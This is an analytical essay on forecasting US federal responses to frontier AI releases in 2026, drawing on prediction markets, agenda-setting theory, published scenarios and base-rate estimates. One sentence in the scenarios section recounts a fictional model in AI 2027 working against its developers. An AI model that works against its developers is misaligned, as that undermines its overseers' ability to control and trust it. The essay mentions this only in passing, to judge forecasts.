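Small markets did much worse. Two weeks before the end of 2025, Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* still gave a 34% chance that the country would have binding safety requirements for AI models by January 1. The question also accepted executive orders, but none was imminent. The market had only four traders, who used play money, so nobody had much reason to correct an old price. The same page gave a 69% chance of such requirements before 2029 and 66% before 2030. These figures can't both be right, because anything that happens before 2029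 also happens before 2030.

RAND's crowd changed its mind much more about executive action. At the end of July 2025, it gave about a 56% chance that the United States would expand export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights that year. By early December, it had lowered that to 10%. A president can tighten or loosen such controls without Congress, so a forecast made months ahead can become outdated quickly.

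### A statute or executive order in 2026

The most popular question for 2026 is Metaculus's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, which resolves the same way as the Metaculus question, summarizes the criteria. To count, a federal law or executive order must introduce at least one new safety requirement for a private entity that develops or deploys AI models. Requirements for risk assessments, safety tests, incident reports or access controls qualify, provided they depend on a model's general capability. Rules for a particular application or audience don't count, and neither do rules on privacy, copyright or federal purchasing.

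| When in 2026 | Probability | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| January | 37% | Manifold, a duplicate market with three traders |
| Early February | 23% | Manifold |
| Early May | 26% | Manifold |
| Late July | 21% | Metaculus, with 820 forecasters |

The forecast was almost the same in July as in February, although in those months Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Trump signed an order on advanced models and the Commerce Department restricted two such models. The forecast did move in between, and in May an automated trading account on Manifold raised its own estimate from 12% to 45% after the White House said it was studying a system to vet new models. Its stated reason was that mandatory safety evaluations would meet the criteria. It also mistakenly cited the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbot safety disclosures and age checks, although a rule aimed at a particular audience doesn't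 count.

Trump's order of June 2 doesn't qualify because it only encourages developers to give the government early access, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. The May draft had already ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, so a careful reader could have predicted this. Metaculus listed the "watered down" order as a reason for a lower probability and the government's request to OpenAI as a reason for a higher one. The request could not itself satisfy the question, but it might have been a sign that a binding order was more likely. With less than four weeks left, no qualifying law or order is known.

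### Questions about the June directive

After the Commerce Department's directive of June 12 took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, users of forecasting sites quickly wrote new questions.

Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) resolves yes only if a new federal law or a final agency rule in the Federal Register sets mandatory requirements for models with hacking or biological abilities similar to or greater than those of Mythos 5. Executive orders, voluntary frameworks and the June 12 directive don't count. Seven traders put the chance at 35%. One of them estimated 15% to 18%, arguing that agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and take comments before making it final, and that no such proposal existed in mid-June. The same trader put the chance of a new statute in an election year at about 3%. Nothing since then is known to qualify,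 so the 15% to 18% estimate looks better than 35%.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release due to demands* by the US government has much broader criteria. It counts if OpenAI gives in to an informal request, and credible news reports can settle the question because the government's reasons may stay secret. Right after the government had taken another company's models offline, four traders put the chance at 20%. The limited launch of GPT-5.6, which the administration requested about two weeks after the directive, appears to meet the criteria.

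Forecasters did better on when the controls would end. In mid-June Kalshi, a real-money exchange, reported a 57% chance that Anthropic would restore Fable 5 before July 1, 67% before July 10 and 75% before July 17. On Manifold, *Will the public officially be able to access Fable 5 again* (2026) stood at 78% for a return by the end of July, not counting a return that excluded foreigners. A notice from Anthropic quoted by Willison (2026) says the controls ended on June 30 and access returned on July 1. If its terms are read literally, the contract for a return before July 1 lost by a day, so someone who had correctly predicted the government's decision could have lost money on it.

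Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement between Anthropic and the administration "a fragile truce". Two days after access returned, Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?* gave a 31% chance of another removal, and none is known to have happened since.

### How wording decides the answer

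In May, Kalshi traders bet on whether Trump would establish a federal review of AI models before their public release. Octagon AI (2026), which publishes automated analyses of such markets, reports that the chance of a review by the end of the year rose from 37% to 66% on May 5 and fell to 48% the next day. Its explanation is unconvincing because it says the same new testing agreements helped cause the rise and then caused the fall. On May 9, traders put the chance at 18% before June 1, 38% before July 1 and 55% before January 1, 2027.

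Trump signed the order on June 2, but it is unclear whether its voluntary framework is the kind of review that the contract describes. The 38% forecast for July 1 gets a Brier score of 0.38 if the framework qualifies and 0.14 if it doesn't (lower is better). A 50% forecast would score 0.25 in either case.

Traders on Polymarket had the same problem. The rules in *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by...?* (2026) require an action that creates a federal process for "reviewing or approving the public release" of new models, but don't specify whether a voluntary process counts. Struct's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30* shows the contract trading at about 25% the day after the signing, and it was still at 27% in mid-June. The order was public by then, so the price was mostly a forecast of how Polymarket would interpret its own rules. In late June the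 contract for July 31 reached 59%, according to Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by July 31?*, but only $524 had been traded on it.

The main government acts of June 2026 count very differently under these rules:

| Question | New statute | Voluntary order of June 2 | Directive to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2025 wording, applied to 2026 | Yes, if binding and specific to AI | No | No | No |
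| Metaculus, statute or order | Yes, if tied to general capability | No | No | No |
| Manifold, rules for Mythos-class models | Yes, if aimed at such models | No | No | No |
| Polymarket, review of releases | Yes, if it creates a review | Unclear | No | No |
| Manifold, OpenAI delay | Only if it delays a release | No | No | Apparently yes |

A forecasting question can also resolve "yes" because of a law unrelated to any jump. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reproduces Kalshi's rules for a contract that stood at 32% in mid-March, before Mythos Preview. Under those rules, a bill would qualify if it barred language models from certain uses, such as talking to customers, though a law barring customer-service chatbots would not count on Metaculus.

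Prices in small markets can also change without any news. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* gives a Polymarket price of 9% in early June. About a week later, CoinRithm's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* gives 35% for the same contract. The 35% was the midpoint between the highest bid, 20 cents, and the lowest offer, 50 cents, and only $14 had been traded in a day. A reader comparing the two figures might think that the directive or the new order had nearly quadrupled the chance of a law.

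### What theories of policy change predict

Political scientists have studied for decades why governments suddenly take up problems they had ignored. Most of their cases involve disasters or slow social change, so a capability jump that has hurt nobody is an unusual test of their explanations.

John Kingdon described three streams that usually run separately: people identify problems, experts develop possible policies, and political conditions change with elections and public opinion. A policy window opens when someone can join a problem to an available solution while politicians are receptive. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that problems reach officials through indicators (such as statistics), feedback on existing programs, and focusing events, a term Kingdon introduced in 1984 for crises or symbols that attract attention.

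Thomas Birkland defined the term more precisely. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*, but his definition does not require a disaster.

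Mythos Preview fits Birkland's theory fairly well. The announcement was sudden, the possible victims included banks and other operators of important software, and news of the model leaked around the time Anthropic was briefing officials. A rise in a general capability index fits much less well, because it points to no particular danger and few people outside the field notice it. The theory therefore predicts that a jump without a disaster will attract officials' attention mainly if someone demonstrates a specific harm it could cause.

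Attention may still not lead to government action. DeLeo and colleagues cite research showing that a single event usually fails to open a policy window, and that repeated experience of the same problem is more likely to open one. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings often attract great attention without changing the law. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) describes how interest groups mobilize after an event and try either to expand the issue or to contain it. Opponents gain from delay, because alarm fades and the drawbacks of acting become clearer. The lobbying that stopped Trump's first signing ceremony in May fits this pattern, though it delayed the order by only 12 days.

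Kingdon's approach puts more weight on which policies officials have ready. A jump should lead to action if a workable policy already exists and politicians want it, and to little otherwise. In April 2026 a testing center and several voluntary agreements were in place, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing provided a model for early access. The president disliked regulation, so a voluntary order was the easiest policy to adopt. The same reasoning explains why ChatGPT led European lawmakers to strengthen a bill already in progress but did not lead Congress to pass a law.

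In their 1993 theory of punctuated equilibrium, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy stays stable for long periods because a small group controls both how people understand an issue and which institutions handle it. They called this arrangement a policy monopoly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that change can come when that monopoly breaks down. Under this theory, most capability jumps will not change policy, but an occasional one will change it a lot, usually after new officials take charge of the issue.

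That happened to some extent after Mythos Preview. The administration had treated AI mainly as a matter of economic competition, but the Treasury and the National Security Agency then became central to its AI policy. WNYC's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* attributes the change to powerful new models that had "spooked some federal officials". But the old outlook survived, and by September *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* (Oliphant, 2026) was contrasting alarm in Washington with the president's enthusiasm. The order was also voluntary, which makes it a small change compared with the large ones the theory describes.

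The theories also help explain why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 met resistance although neither was a clear jump. DeLeo and colleagues note that indicators can act like a sudden event when they build up quickly, as case counts did during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Several releases with similar hacking abilities within a few months could have had that effect. The models' abilities were on trend, but officials had much less time to prepare for each release.

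Governments are probably more likely to respond when harm has occurred. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) reports that earlier AI rules often followed high-profile incidents involving discrimination, secrecy or surveillance. Yet the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which had an identifiable victim, has led to a lawsuit by California but no federal law. It may be too early to judge, since Birkland usually looks for effects over two years.

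The theories' main weakness as forecasting tools is that they explain events only afterwards. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, calls his own theory "entirely retrodictive". Nobody can know how much attention an event will get until they see its effects. Forecasters can use the theories to decide what to watch, but can't get a probability from them.

### What the scenarios got right

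Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the government's likely reaction in detail in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027 as officials grasped what AI could do. He thought no startup could handle superintelligence by itself, and he expected the government to be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028, with leading researchers working in a secure facility.

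The alarm came at the early end of Aschenbrenner's range, and security officials were prominent in it, as he had predicted. But the administration has not taken over AI development. Private companies still own and sell the leading models, and in its June order the administration asks for at most 30 days of early access. The forecasting company FutureSearch cites a report about the first meeting of a White House "Super Intelligence" task force. A task force is much less than a government project, but Aschenbrenner's forecast has up to two years left to run.

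The scenario *AI 2027* describes the government in more detail. In January 2027 its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, decides not to release a new model because of its dangers. The company shows the model to officials, who are most interested in its use for cyberwarfare. China steals the model in February, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. In October, after a leak suggests that a later model is working against its developers, the government sets up a committee to oversee the company jointly with its leaders.

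The scenario correctly predicted that a company would withhold a model and that hacking would be the ability that worried officials. Both happened about nine months earlier than in the scenario, which overestimated the general pace of AI progress but placed the first government reaction too late. It also described one dominant company working closely with the Pentagon. In reality, Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon and had several companies close behind it, and the government's strongest action was to cut off foreign users.

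Such partial matches are hard to score. Neither work attached a probability to each government action, and some details in a story with dozens of them will match events by chance. Long chains of events are also less likely than they seem. If a scenario needs five steps and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a 17% chance (0.7⁵). Scenarios are more useful for suggesting possible government actions than for estimating how likely they are. Neither work mentioned a Commerce Department letter that would take an American company's product off the market.

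### An estimate from past cases

Counting past cases gives a probability that anyone can check. One simple method is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event followed *k* of *n* similar cases, the estimated chance that it follows the next one is

P = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that, before looking at any cases, every possible value of the true chance *p* is equally likely. After *k* successes in *n* independent cases, the weight on each value is proportional to *p*^*k*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*), and the weighted average is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so even an event that has never happened gets an estimated chance above zero.

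For US federal responses, a reasonable set of seven cases is: GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT with GPT-4, o1 with o3, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5, and Mythos Preview. ChatGPT and GPT-4 must count as one case because the same government acts followed both. A formal action here means a signed order or legal directive, issued within a year of the release, that constrains or reviews advanced models and that officials linked at least partly to the release.

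Two of the seven cases meet this definition. Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Trump's Executive Order 14409 followed Mythos Preview. The estimated chance of a formal action after the next such case is

(2 + 1) / (7 + 2) ≈ 33%.

No release led to a new federal statute within a year, so the estimate for a statute is

(0 + 1) / (7 + 2) ≈ 11%.

The year after Mythos Preview does not end until April 2027. Leaving that case out of the count for statutes raises the estimate slightly, to 12.5%. The uncertainty is large because there are so few cases. Under the rule's assumptions, the 90% interval for the true chance is 11% to 60% for a formal action and under 1% to 31% for a statute.

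These figures apply only if the next model is comparable to the famous ones. To forecast the response to a particular future release, they have to be combined with the chance that it is a jump. Suppose the next flagship model has a 40% chance of being one. Suppose also that a model on the old trend has a 15% chance of provoking a formal action, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did so, and a 3% chance of leading to a statute. These three inputs are illustrative. They give

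P(formal action) = 0.4 × 33% + 0.6 × 15% ≈ 22%

P(statute) = 0.4 × 11% + 0.6 × 3% ≈ 6%

Raising the chance of a jump from 20% to 60% increases the first result only from 19% to 26%. The same result goes from 13% to 33% when the chance of action after a jump goes from 11% to 60%, the two ends of its interval. With these inputs, a better understanding of how officials react would improve the policy forecast more than a better capability forecast would.

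### Weaknesses of the count

The largest weakness is the choice of cases. People remember ChatGPT partly because governments reacted to it, so a list of famous models contains too many reactions. On the other hand, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 were well known without being clear jumps in ability. Other reasonable choices give very different results for a formal action:

| Cases counted | Actions | Cases | Estimate |
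|---|---|---|---|
| The seven cases above | 2 | 7 | 33% |
| Only large gains in ability (GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4, o1 with o3, Mythos Preview) | 2 | 5 | 43% |
| The seven plus ten less famous releases that led to no action | 2 | 17 | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 | 0 | 3 | 20% |

The estimate also depends on what counts as an action. Trump's June order imposes no duty on developers, so it would not count if only binding acts did. Mythos Preview would then stay on the list only because of the directive against its successors. Treating those successors as separate models would reduce the count to one in seven, which gives an estimate of 22%.

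The government has also changed since most of these cases. Biden issued his order after an AI product became popular, while Trump issued his after a model demonstrated skill at hacking, and the two presidents disagreed about whether developers should have binding duties. Now that the White House has a secret testing framework, a release that would once have required a new order may go through a private review instead. Formal action could therefore become less likely even as officials become more likely to examine the model. The autumn releases in the last row of the table are the most relevant to this arrangement, but there are only three of them and none has been out for a full year.

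Developers adapt too. When the June directive arrived, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. FutureSearch notes that the company has since offered Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 only to vetted US organizations, and expects that Anthropic could now keep Fable available in the United States under similar controls. Another directive like the one in June might have much less effect on the public. Companies can also offer early access or limit a launch themselves, which gives officials less reason to act. A forecast of government action can therefore prove wrong because a developer believed it and took these steps first.

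Companies also try to change the rules before they apply. In *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model*, published in October 2026, 24/7 Wall St. relayed a Politico report that the company was privately promoting a bill to limit the government's power to block superintelligent models. Officials could intervene only over a risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which are also the thresholds for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. The bill would make an intervention like the one over Fable 5 harder to justify, but the article's claim that it would make preventive action nearly impossible goes too far if officials only have to show a risk. The bill would also be a new federal statute, so a question about whether Congress will regulate AI could resolve "yes" because of a law that restrains the government.

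### Signs that should change the estimate

A forecaster can update the odds of government action as evidence arrives by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if action is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if action isn't coming. The illustrative 22% probability corresponds to odds of 0.22/0.78, or about 0.28. From there, a sign that is three times as likely when action is coming as when it isn't raises the probability to 46%, and one that is half as likely lowers it to 12%.

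Some of the most useful signs appear before a model is released. Officials are more likely to intervene if the model matches or exceeds the strongest existing ones at hacking or biology, if the developer plans to offer it widely at once, and if government testers have had little time with it. They are less likely to intervene if testers have had weeks of early access and the launch is limited to vetted users. Forecasters should sharply raise their estimate of the chance of intervention if a developer refuses to take part in a review, because officials would then have to choose between allowing the release and using their legal powers.

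After a release, the strongest sign that a government will act would be serious harm to identifiable victims, especially if several incidents involve the same ability. A credible report that users can defeat a model's safeguards is also important, since such a report led to the June directive within days. Which officials respond matters too. The April meeting with bank executives showed that AI had become more than a technology issue. Public concern from a White House technology adviser alone would be weaker evidence.

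The signs of binding rules are different and usually take longer to appear. A proposed rule in the Federal Register requiring tests for advanced models would make a final rule much more likely. An interim final rule would be a stronger sign, because it can take effect before the agency considers public comments. For a statute, the signs to look for are a committee vote, support from leaders of both parties and agreement on whether federal law will override state laws. Hearings and newly introduced bills are too common to be strong evidence. Pending bills lapse in early January, so few would be close to passage if a jump came soon afterwards.

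Market prices are worth following if enough people are trading and the gap between bids and offers is narrow. When a price rises suddenly, forecasters should check the question's resolution rules before changing their forecasts. For example, if Trump makes the testing framework mandatory by executive order, the Metaculus question could resolve "yes" overnight, while the Manifold question on Mythos-class models would stay at "no" until an agency published a final rule or Congress passed a law.
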